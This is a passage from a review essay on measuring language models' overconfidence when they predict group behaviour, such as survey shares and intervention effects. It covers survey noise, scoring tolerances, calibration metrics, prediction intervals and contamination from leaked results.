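A benchmark's average gap depends heavily on its mix of hard and easy questions. Michael and colleagues' 11 models were overconfident by 25 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 12 on reading comprehension. For the same models, a benchmark with two reading questions for every logic puzzle would have an average gap of about zero, while one made up entirely of logic puzzles would show overconfidence of 25 points.

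Researchers have argued for decades about whether people's overconfidence depends on how hard the task is. If a quiz writer picks many trick questions, people will do worse than their general knowledge would lead them to expect and will seem overconfident. The writer can instead draw questions at random from a whole subject, such as all pairs of countries when the quiz asks which has the larger population. In their review, Juslin and colleagues found that such representative questions gave different results from hand-picked ones, and that difficulty alone did not explain the difference.

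A representative benchmark for group prediction would match the questions researchers want models to answer. These may be harder than average, because researchers have little reason to ask a model about an opinion that pollsters measured last month. The low scores on SimBench also suggest that predicting group behaviour is hard. If it is, and if overconfidence rises with difficulty, models should be quite overconfident about groups, though less so in scenarios they find easy.

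### Whether users can tell hard questions from easy ones

Defenders of the first view can reply that this dependence on difficulty makes little difference to users, who usually do not know whether a question is hard for the model. A stated confidence of 85% that is too low on easy questions and far too high on hard ones will still mislead them, and the harm will be greatest where the model is least accurate.

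There is good evidence that people would struggle to tell which tasks are hard for a model. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty for models by the share of eight models that got it wrong. On two collections of competition mathematics, this measure's correlations with difficulty for people were only 0.35 and 0.54. Xu and colleagues likewise found that models sometimes did better on college questions than on high school questions in the same subject. A pollster's sense of which survey questions are easy to predict might be an equally poor guide to which ones a model will get right.

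Asking the model how hard a question is may not help much. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of each problem on a graduate economics exam. They recognised the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little to do with how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy.

Results from Brazilian university entrance exams are more encouraging. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported low uncertainty, and their accuracy fell steadily as their uncertainty rose. They also reported more uncertainty about questions they considered difficult, though that only shows that their two ratings agree.

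The reply is strongest against a model whose confidence hardly changes, such as Claude Haiku 3 on LifeEval, because its stated confidence of 80% gives almost no information about its chance of being right. The reply is weaker when confidence changes in the right direction but by too little. If the model whose confidence follows the formula 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy averages 50% confidence on a test, a user who knows the formula can work out that it got about 20% right. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

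Users can also look for signs of difficulty other than stated confidence. Bao and colleagues reworded each mathematics problem in seven ways and checked whether a model's answers agreed. Disagreement correlated at 0.53 and 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the problem, about twice as high as a measure based on token probabilities. Disagreement remained informative on problems that the model had originally answered correctly. Someone predicting a survey result could do the same with seven wordings of the question. Widely scattered predictions would be a reason to distrust the model's 85%, though a model whose predictions agree closely could still be making the same mistake each time.

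## The view that the question has barely been tested

Researchers have mostly measured models' overconfidence on logic problems, exam questions, programming and sport. A sceptic can therefore accept nearly every result so far and still say we do not know whether models are overconfident about collective behaviour.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test needs a prediction about a group, the model's own confidence in that prediction, and scoring that allows for noise in the human data.

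A test of this question needs predictions about groups, because the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy varies so much across tasks that we can infer little about its size on a survey of Brazilians from results on logic puzzles or reading passages. The model also has to supply a confidence level for each prediction, because overconfidence can't be measured from accuracy alone.

Survey noise can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose the true share is 62%, and a model predicts 62% with 95% confidence that it is within five points. A survey of 100 people will land more than five points from the true share about 30% of the time. A model whose predictions always matched the true share would therefore appear to be right only about 70% of the time when scored against surveys of that size, and so overconfident by about 25 points. Elections and awards don't have this problem,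 since their results are known exactly.

### Error, variety and confidence

Some faults in a prediction can be mistaken for overconfidence. Suppose people answer a survey question on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. A model that predicts 20, 40, 20, 10 and 10% is wrong because it places the group too far towards disagreement. A model that predicts 2, 10, 76, 10 and 2% gets the average right but shows too little variety. This is compression, which means predicting less variety within a group, or smaller differences between groups, than the human data show. A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its prediction is close, and either model could give 30% or 95%.

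For a group, the 76% is the predicted share of people who will choose the middle option. It would measure the model's certainty if the model were predicting one person's answer, so compression, which narrows the distribution, is easy to mistake for confidence. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup. A model could make this mistake about people even when its confidence in its answer is low.

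The variety of answers a model predicts also depends on how researchers ask for them. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simple prompt changes brought models closer to the full spread of human answers on 144 moral scenarios and 38 survey questions about family and gender from 32 countries. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* reports that when a model predicts the whole distribution of answers directly, groups appear less uniform than they are.

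Accuracy and confidence can also move in opposite directions. When Schwager and colleagues showed models a longer history of a reader's reactions, accuracy rose and confidence fell. A study that reported only the errors would have missed the fall in confidence.

A word-association task shows how a model can misjudge how common a response is without claiming any certainty. Buchanan and Maxwell, in *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?*, describe 100 college students who each hear a word, such as "lost", and say the first word that comes to mind. The task is to estimate how many would give a particular reply, such as "found". People's estimates are biased and rise too little from rare replies to common ones. The models did worse, treating many replies as about equally likely and sometimes giving rarer ones higher estimates.

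Suppose 60 students say "found" and 5 say "keys", and a model estimates 40 for both. Both estimates are badly wrong, but the model has given no estimate of its own accuracy. If asked for one, it might add "give or take 40", a margin large enough to cover both errors. Buchanan and Maxwell could hardly have asked, because they used BERT-type models, which fill in missing words and do not hold conversations. They took the probability of the reply word and rescaled it to match the range of the human figures. They use the word "miscalibrate", but only to mean that guessed shares match real ones poorly.

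Token probabilities can be ambiguous even in a large and careful study. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 statements, and read the probability of "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would agree. If a model gave "yes" a 90% probability for "Eighty percent of success is showing up", it would be 33 points too high on this reading, because 12 of the 21 people who rated that statement (57%) agreed. But the 90% could also be the model's certainty about its own opinion, in which case there would be no correct answer to compare it with.

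Nguyen and colleagues also asked models whether most people would agree, and the probability a model gave to "yes" could serve as its confidence in a prediction about a group. But they kept only the more probable answer when scoring whether models had the majority right. Anyone who rescored the data would have to account for sampling noise. If 57% of all people agree with the statement about showing up, a new sample of 21 would have a majority against it about one time in four.

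### Studies that come close to a direct test

*Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2024) used a language model to forecast an election but did not measure the model's confidence. GPT-4o played American voters in the 2024 presidential election. The simulated voters alone gave the Republicans 319 electoral votes, and a mixture of simulated votes and past results gave 310. The actual total was 312. The paper's 95% interval is for how much weight the mixture should put on past elections.

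*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) does have models report their confidence when they score 14 social-science constructs. A score counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance of a human label. But the labels are not statistics about a group.

Three studies come closer to testing the question. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probability distributions over averages such as the pay in a type of job or the weight of adults with diabetes. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) examines models' 95% intervals for health, personality and labour statistics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had models forecast the effects of interventions before the results were public.

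| Study | What the model predicted | A group's behaviour? | Confidence from the model? | Noise allowed for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Answers to logic problems | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly exam answers | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Michael and colleagues | Quiz answers, ages at death | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Schwager and colleagues | One reader's next reaction | No | Token probability | Not needed |
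| *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* | Human labels | No | Yes | Partly, by a tolerance |
| Nel | 300 events, 24 of them elections | Partly | Yes | Not needed |
| Cash and colleagues, awards | Nine Academy Awards | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Hu and colleagues | Splits of survey answers | Yes | No | No confidence to score |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Average ratings in 90 societies | Yes | No | No confidence to score |
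| Li and Ji | Effects of climate messages | Yes | No | No confidence to score |
| Jiang and colleagues | Survey averages, state vote shares | Yes | No | No confidence to score |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Agreement with statements | Yes | No | No confidence to score |
| Buchanan and Maxwell | Shares of students giving a word | Yes | No | No confidence to score |
| Renda and colleagues | Average pay, health, company funding | Partly | Yes | No |
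| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | Health, personality and labour statistics | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Vivalt | Effects of interventions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only two rows pass on every count. One is the Academy Awards test, which covers nine votes in a single year.

The other, Vivalt's, is much larger and covers 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them about randomised experiments. One question was how a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic read the researchers' published plans, without web access, and gave an average forecast and an 80% interval. The prompt told them to include in the interval both their uncertainty about the effect and the sampling error in the eventual result.

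For five of the models, the intervals contained the reported result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they did so 65.3% of the time, and it was the only model for which Vivalt could rule out a true rate of 80%. Wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so their width partly reflected how hard each effect was to predict. These results are the best evidence against the view that models are generally overconfident when predicting group behaviour.

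Each model was tested on between 21 and 36 papers, so the test could miss a moderate shortfall in coverage, and Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The intervals also combine two kinds of uncertainty, sampling noise and the limits of the model's own knowledge. By Vivalt's figures, sampling noise made up about 39% of the squared error of GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, on the questions with known standard errors. A model can estimate much of that noise from the planned number of participants, so good coverage may come partly from that calculation and not only from a realistic estimate of how much the model knows.

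Renda and colleagues found that their models were overconfident about company funding and health but underconfident about pay. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark averages contain sampling error, but they scored the models as though the averages were exact. This tends to make models look more overconfident than they are, so the finding of underconfidence about pay is more reliable than the findings of overconfidence.

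The worst figures come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, where the 95% intervals of 11 models contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The benchmarks would have to be very noisy to explain a shortfall of that size. Vivalt's models had a full study plan and were told to include sampling error, which may explain part of the difference.

The claim that nobody has tested this question is therefore too strong for the effects of interventions. It is more accurate for opinions and norms, although Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, set out to compare people's and models' belief distributions with the true distribution.

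### False precision in simulated samples

A researcher who has not asked a model for its confidence can still calculate an interval from simulated respondents. If 1,000 simulated people give 60% agreement, the usual formula for a 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}}\approx0.03$$

so the researcher reports 60%, plus or minus three points. With 10,000 simulated people the margin is one point, and with 100,000 it is 0.3. But the true share could be 50% all along.

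The formula assumes that errors in different people's answers are independent and tend to cancel. Simulated people all come from the same model, so if it makes agreement ten points too likely, it does so for everyone. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=0.01+0.00024$$

The bias makes up 98% of the total, and a larger sample can only reduce the other 2%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic Economic Modeling* against using sampling variance alone to measure uncertainty, because enough simulated choices will shrink the interval almost to nothing without reducing the bias.

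In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) tested such intervals using simulated answers to an American election survey in which people rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they feel towards groups such as Republicans or Muslims. Intervals calculated as if the simulated people were real contained the true average in only 3% of cases. The simulated answers also varied too little, which narrowed the intervals and made them miss the true average more often.

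Agreement between two simulations is weak evidence that they are accurate. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), two methods of simulating respondents were both too high or both too low on 24 of 27 questions, compared with the real average. If their errors were unrelated, this would have happened on about half. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the researcher's decisions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that different choices in building a simulated sample can change the estimates dramatically, even for simple effects.

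The same problems occur in methods that don't use language models. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) tests multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard way of estimating opinion from small samples of real people. The method's 95% intervals contained the benchmark 85.8% of the time with 50 respondents and 81.9% with 800, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

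In all these cases the overconfidence is the analyst's, because the model never gave the interval of plus or minus three points. If asked directly, the model might have given a range of 45% to 70% that contained the true level of agreement. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) addresses the analyst's overconfidence by limiting the number of simulated respondents, which keeps the interval wide enough to cover the bias.

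### Whether a plain figure is a confident claim

Someone who thinks the existing evidence is good enough can reply that every answer a model gives amounts to a claim about its accuracy. Readers will take an unhedged "62%" as reliable, and if the model gives a probability, anyone can score it.

The part about readers has experimental support. Sun and colleagues had people solve logic problems alone and then with a model's answers and stated confidence in view. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but people's confidence in their own answers rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence more than doubled. Confidence also rose among people who saw the model's answers without its stated confidence. This is a real harm, but it is separate from the model's own confidence, because an underconfident model could still leave its readers too sure. *What large language models know and what people think they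 know* examines the difference between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence.

When a model predicts an event or an individual's survey answer, the probability it gives is both its forecast and its confidence. An example is a 70% chance that a candidate will win. *Survey Response Generation* tested predictions of individual survey answers and found that calibration was best when models wrote out a probability for each option, and often poor when researchers used token probabilities.

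The reply needs an extra assumption when the prediction is a share. A prediction that 62% agree has an error but no stated confidence, so whether it counts as overconfident depends on the margin the scorer assigns to it. Read literally, 62% means within half a point, and almost every pollster would be overconfident by that standard. With a margin of ten points, many of the same predictions would look cautious.

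Vivalt's results suggest that when a model gives only a single figure, it could often have given a reasonable interval too, since most of the models did so when asked. In the Psychonomic Society podcast, Cash says that chatbots sound as if they know exactly what they are talking about, and recommends asking them how confident they are.

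## Scoring a model's stated confidence against a population figure

Scoring a model's stated confidence is easy when the outcome is clear, such as who won an election. Scoring it against a survey result is harder, because the researcher has to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct and how to allow for error in the survey itself. Either choice can make a model that looked overconfident look underconfident, so the researcher should make both before seeing any results.

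### Choosing a tolerance

A prediction of 62% will almost never be exactly right, so "correct" has to mean within some margin, known as the tolerance. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* defines perfect calibration at a tolerance *ε* as

$$P\left(|\hat{y}-y|\le\varepsilon \mid \text{confidence}=q\right)=q$$

where *ŷ* is the prediction and *y* is the true value. Of the predictions with 85% confidence, 85% should fall within *ε* of the truth.

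A small change in the tolerance can turn measured overconfidence into underconfidence. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas et al., 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted the average answers to 22 questions in a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.06, so about half the predictions were within 0.06 of the survey average, and 14 of the 22 (64%) were within 0.10. The researchers did not ask for the model's confidence, but if it had been 60% every time, the model would have been overconfident by about ten points at a tolerance of 0.06 and underconfident by about four points at 0.10.

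The prompt should therefore state the tolerance, since "60% sure" means little without it. Asking about several tolerances, such as two, five and ten points, also shows whether confidence rises as the task gets easier. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly rose. One tolerance may not suit every question, because five points is strict for a share near 50% but very loose for an opinion that 3% of people hold, where any prediction from 0% to 8% would count as correct.

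### Allowing for error in the survey

Suppose a model predicts 62% agreement and is 85% sure of being within five points. A survey of 500 people then finds 55%. The prediction is seven points from the survey result, so simple scoring counts it as a miss. But the survey has a standard error of

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{500}}\approx2.2\text{ points}$$

and the true share could easily be 57% or more, which would make the prediction correct. If the survey is all we know about the true share, we can treat that share as normally distributed around 55% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The chance that it lies between 57% and 67% is

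$$\Phi\left(\frac{67-55}{2.2}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{57-55}{2.2}\right)\approx1.00-0.82=0.18$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The prediction earns 0.18 instead of 0. Near hits lose credit in the same way. If the survey had found 58%, simple scoring would give the prediction a full point, while this method would give it about two thirds.

These fractions can be used directly in a calibration measure. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) replaces the share of correct predictions in each confidence bin with the average of such probabilities. In Leznik's simulation, a model that always gave the right probability scored zero on this measure. Its ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) stayed at about 0.115 no matter how much data he added, because he had rounded each true probability to 0 or 1. Michael and colleagues made a similar change to LifeEval,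 where they had planned to score each guess as a hit or a miss but used the probability from the life tables instead.

Partial credit works well on LifeEval but less well with surveys, because the 0.18 is calculated as if the model's prediction were no evidence about the true share. In the earlier example, a model whose predictions always equalled the true share seemed right only about 70% of the time against surveys of 100 people. Partial credit lowers this to an average of 53%, because the calculation adds survey error to results that already contain it. The correction can therefore make an accurate model look even more overconfident.

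A better method also uses the model's track record. Suppose its predictions typically miss survey results by 4.6 points (the root mean square), and the surveys have standard errors of 2.2 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the predictions typically miss the true shares by

$$\sqrt{4.6^2-2.2^2}\approx4.0\text{ points}$$

If the model's errors are not systematically too high or too low, we can combine its prediction of 62%, give or take 4.0 points, with the survey's estimate of 55%, give or take 2.2. The best estimate of the true share is then about 56.6%, and the chance that the prediction was within five points of the true share rises from 18% to a little over 40%.

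It is also possible to correct the accuracy of a whole bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a formula that amounts to

$$\text{true accuracy}=\frac{\text{observed accuracy}-f}{h-f}$$

where *h* is the chance that the benchmark marks a correct prediction as correct, and *f* is the chance that it marks a wrong one as correct. If *h* is 0.9, *f* is 0.1 and the observed accuracy is 70%, the true accuracy is 75%. A model with 85% confidence would then be overconfident by ten points instead of 15. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of correction needs only the average error rate in each bin, with no need to decide which particular labels are wrong. Both works deal with mislabelled data in classification, so a researcher using surveys would first have to estimate *h* and *f* from the surveys' standard errors and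 the model's typical misses.

The simplest solution is to have the model predict the survey result itself and include sampling error in its confidence, as Vivalt did with the effects of interventions. Hit-or-miss scoring is then fair, but the stated confidence mixes sampling error with the model's uncertainty about the population.

None of these methods deals with disagreement about which population figure to use as the benchmark. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* uses a Korean survey of media use, broken down by sex and age. Weighting the answers to represent the population changed a group's figure by 2.0 points on average and by as much as 13.3. The simulated "teenagers" were all 19, while the survey's were aged 10 to 19. One model's estimates for the simulated group were off by 11.8 points when compared with the survey's teenagers, but by 7.5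 when compared with its 19-year-olds. A confidence score would be misleading if the model and the survey were describing different people.

### The direction of the error

Studies should always report the signed gap alongside ECE, because ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives an example using a model that chooses between options. After training on clean data, the model had an ECE of 7.0% and was overconfident by 6.6 points. After training on data with 10% random errors, it had almost the same ECE, 6.4%, but was underconfident by 4.6 points.

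Errors can also cancel within a bin, which lowers the ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) constructs an extreme case in which overconfident and underconfident predictions share a bin and the ECE is only 0.003. Small samples inflate the ECE, because chance alone produces some gap between confidence and accuracy. For one group of 25 items, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) puts the ECE expected from chance at 0.20. An ECE for the 24 election questions in KalshiBench would therefore have meant very little.

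### Whether confidence separates right from wrong predictions

A model that is 70% confident every time and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which predictions to trust. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to correct predictions than to wrong ones.

The Brier score reflects both properties. If we group predictions by their stated confidence, it splits into

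$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the confidence in group *k*, *o*<sub>k</sub> is the share of that group that was correct, and *ō* is overall accuracy. The calibration term is a penalty for confidence that does not match accuracy. Resolution lowers the score when high-confidence and low-confidence predictions really do differ in accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on overall accuracy, so no change to the stated confidences can reduce it.

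The three invented models below each make 100 predictions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Calibration | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% on 50, 50% on 50 | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| C | 95% on 50, 75% on 50 | 90% and 50% | +15 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.203 |

Model C is overconfident by 15 points but has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated model A, so a Brier score alone cannot show whether a model is overconfident. Model C is also more useful than model A, because a user who learned how often its 95% and 75% predictions came true could correct its confidence to match model B's. Model A's confidence could not be improved this way. Brier scores also cannot be compared across tolerances, because a tolerance wide enough to make 95% of predictions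 correct reduces the uncertainty term from 0.21 to about 0.05.

A direct measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is 50% for model A, the same as guessing, and 74% for models B and C.

The difference between calibration and ranking also appears in real data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested how well models infer voters' ethnicity from their names. In Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.16 compared with 0.10 for a standard method that uses census tables. But several language models were at least as good as the standard method at ranking members of a group ahead of non-members. This task is about individuals, so it only illustrates the difference.

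Discrimination, the ability to give good predictions higher confidence than bad ones, would be especially valuable for survey predictions, because it may be hard to tell which ones are good without it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* describes an attempt to predict a model's accuracy on American poll questions from the wording of the question and the group it was about. For one way of prompting the model, the attempt did worse than assuming average accuracy for every question.

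### Comparing the model with simpler methods

An error of eight points could be impressive on one question and poor on another, so the model's error should be compared with those of other methods. An obvious one is to reuse the previous survey's figures. In the Korean study, this gave an average error of 3.7 points, while panels of simulated people were off by about 14 points before any correction. Even giving every group the same overall average did better than the panels, with an error of about 12 points in a test on groups missing from the sample. The previous survey had an advantage because it covered 9,699 people, but anyone choosing between reusing it and simulating a panel would have that advantage too.

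Last year's survey helps much less when a question is new. Bafna and colleagues ranked their 22 questions by average answer and compared the model's ranking with the real one. The rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical methods based on the previous year's answers. They also split the real respondents into random halves, whose rankings correlated at 0.98, so almost all of the model's shortfall was its own error. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the two halves correlated at only 0.35. No method could have scored near 1 against data that noisy, but the model's 0.08 was still poor.

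Comparing a model's prediction for a country with a regional average shows whether the model knows anything about that particular country. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, replacing the country in the prompt with a random one. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.765 with the right country and 0.764 with the wrong one, where 1 is a perfect match, so the country's name apparently contributed almost nothing to its score. Further training on survey data widened the gap, with scores of 0.812 and 0.787 respectively. The models tested were all fairly small, and stronger ones may use the country much more.

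Statistical models can also be hard to beat, at least at predicting individual answers. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), ordinary regression predicted life satisfaction in 64 countries better than four language models did. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, did not always beat a method based on the similarity in meaning between questions. These comparisons are fair only if the simpler method has not been given the answers it has to predict. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore fits its statistical baselines on one half of the respondents and tests them on people from the other half.

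A researcher can also assign a confidence to a simple forecasting method. If last year's figure was within five points of this year's on 80% of past questions, the researcher can predict last year's figure every time with 80% confidence. If that record holds, the method is well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. A model that is more accurate but badly overconfident could still have a higher, and therefore worse, score.

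Testing human forecasters would show whether only models are overconfident on these questions. The forecasters should get the same questions, tolerance and background information as the models, much as people and models got the same task in the Academy Awards test. Pollsters and country specialists would be a more useful comparison than the general public, because a model might replace their judgement.

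### Resampling whole questions and countries

A benchmark with thousands of predictions may contain much less information than it seems to. Suppose a model predicts the answers to 50 questions in each of 90 countries and gets 70% of the 4,500 predictions right. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error on that 70% would be about 1.3 points. But a model that misjudges a question in Norway will probably misjudge it in Sweden too. If the correlation between results on the same question is 0.3, the variance is larger by a factor of

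$$1+(90-1)\times0.3=27.7$$

and the margin of error is about seven points. The 4,500 predictions are worth about 160 independent ones. An overconfidence gap of five points would look conclusive on the first calculation and could easily be chance on the second.

Resampling deals with this even if the researcher doesn't know the correlation. The researcher draws 50 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same with the countries. The researcher then calculates the gap from the model's predictions for the chosen questions and countries. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an interval. When comparing a model with last year's survey, the researcher should score both on the same draws. If neighbouring countries are very alike, it may be safer to draw whole regions.

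The number of questions is often the main limit on precision. Bafna and colleagues had 1,161 real respondents but only 22 questions. When they resampled the questions, the interval around their correlation of 0.71 ran from 0.34 to 0.90. More respondents would have done little to narrow the interval.

Rerunning the model does not increase the number of questions either. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* reports one interval for the sampling of human respondents and a separate range for the differences between three runs of the model.

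### Whether calibration makes sense when people disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration is the wrong thing to measure when people disagree about the answer. They used a task in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Researchers usually treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. If people split 60, 30 and 10%, a program that predicted this split perfectly would give the majority's choice a probability of 60%. It would look underconfident by 40 points, because that choice always counts as correct.

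On the real data, a perfect predictor of the human split had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a much older language model. Baan and colleagues recommend instead measuring the distance between the predicted and human splits, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences. A standard adjustment to RoBERTa's probabilities cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human split only from 0.26 to 0.22.

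Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep calibration but change what counts as correct. They score each prediction against the answer of a randomly chosen person, so a 60% probability for an answer is right if 60% of people give it. They also show that adjusting a model to match majority answers, the usual target, can worsen its calibration against individual answers. In a simulated example, this adjustment cut expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against individual answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

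Baan and colleagues' objection is right for their own task, but it does not apply to stated confidence in a population figure. Suppose a model predicts 62% agreement and is 85% sure of being within five points. The 62% already describes the disagreement in the population. The true share is a fact however divided people are, so the 85% can be well or badly calibrated. The objection does apply when a researcher treats the 62% as the model's confidence and the majority view as the correct answer.

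The distance between the predicted and real splits is a good measure of error, and Cao and colleagues likewise compare the whole predicted distribution of answers with the real one. To test for overconfidence as well, a researcher could ask the model to predict the split and then give the probability that its prediction is within a distance of, say, 0.10 from the real split.

### Wording, order and leaked results

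The measured gap also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence, so a result from one method doesn't describe the model in general. In the audit of 14 social-science constructs, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.46 for stated confidence and 0.18 or 0.60 for token probabilities, depending on the method.

On HaluEval, Michael and colleagues' prompt presented each supplied answer as one the model had already given. Models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own, so the prompt may have caused some of the overconfidence on that set.

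A model asked for its confidence before answering can only estimate how well it does on questions of that kind. If asked afterwards, it can judge the particular answer, but it may also be inclined to defend it. Both models' estimates rose after Cash and colleagues' drawing game, but this doesn't isolate the effect of asking before or after, because the models were estimating a total score and had played a whole round in between. A researcher could test the effect directly by asking for confidence before the answer on a random half of the questions and after it on the other half.

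Leaked results are a more serious problem because they can hide overconfidence completely. Suppose a model is 80% confident on every question. It gets 60% of new questions right, but 95% of those whose results were in its training data. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 77.5%, only 2.5 points below its confidence. On new questions, which are the ones researchers need predictions for, the gap is 20 points.

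Michael and colleagues removed about half of the LifeEval answers because they showed signs of memorised life tables, and the models were still overconfident on the hardest versions of the task. This check is useful but incomplete, because a model may rely on a memorised figure without mentioning it.

Using a survey conducted after the model's training is safer, but if the survey repeats old questions, the model may still benefit from having seen earlier results. The Korean figures changed so little from year to year that a model could do well by recalling the previous ones. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey began, and used only questions that were new that year or had new answer scales. The model could not have memorised the results, though it may have seen similar questions in other surveys.

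## Testing prediction intervals and belief distributions

With a prediction interval, the model sets the margin, whereas with a single confidence the researcher has to choose the tolerance. The model might give 1–5% for a rare opinion and 45–70% for a divisive one, with 90% confidence in both. Some models give a range without being told to. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that GPT-5.1 does this when asked only for Montreal's population in 2027.

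A belief distribution contains more detail than a prediction interval. For the share of a country's people who agree with a statement, a model might assign a 10% probability to 41–50%, 25% to 51–60%, 45% to 61–70% and 20% to 71–80%. The most likely band is 61–70%, but the model assigns more probability below that band (35%) than above it (20%), which an interval would not show.

Both formats can reveal overprecision over a series of questions. With intervals, the researcher measures coverage, the proportion of intervals that contain the true value. With distributions, the researcher can check how often the true value falls in the band to which the model gave the highest probability. If that probability averages 45% but the true value falls in the band on only 25% of questions, the model is overprecise.

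### Coverage and the interval score

A well-calibrated model's 90% intervals should have a coverage of about 90%. But a model could reach that figure by answering "0–100%" on nine questions out of ten and giving an absurdly narrow range on the tenth. Researchers therefore also use the interval score, which penalises both width and misses:

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

Here *l* and *u* are the ends of the interval, and *d* is how far the true value falls outside it, or zero if it falls inside. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each point of distance adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. If the true share is 55%, four possible intervals score as follows.

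| 90% interval | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–66% | 6 | 5 | 6 + 100 = 106 |
| 50–70% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 54–56% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0–100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The factor 2/*α* means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting an interval that matches its beliefs. Suppose a model raises the lower end of its interval by one point. The narrower width improves the score by one point, but the penalty grows by 20 points if the truth lies below the interval. The change improves the expected score only if the model gives that a probability of less than one in 20. The best interval therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a central 90% interval should.

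Qin and Andriushchenko compute the score on the logarithms of their quantities, which range from fractions to more than 100,000, because the largest would otherwise dominate the average. For percentages, the score is easier to interpret without logarithms, but a five-point miss then counts the same at 3% as at 50%.

### Intervals that do not widen enough

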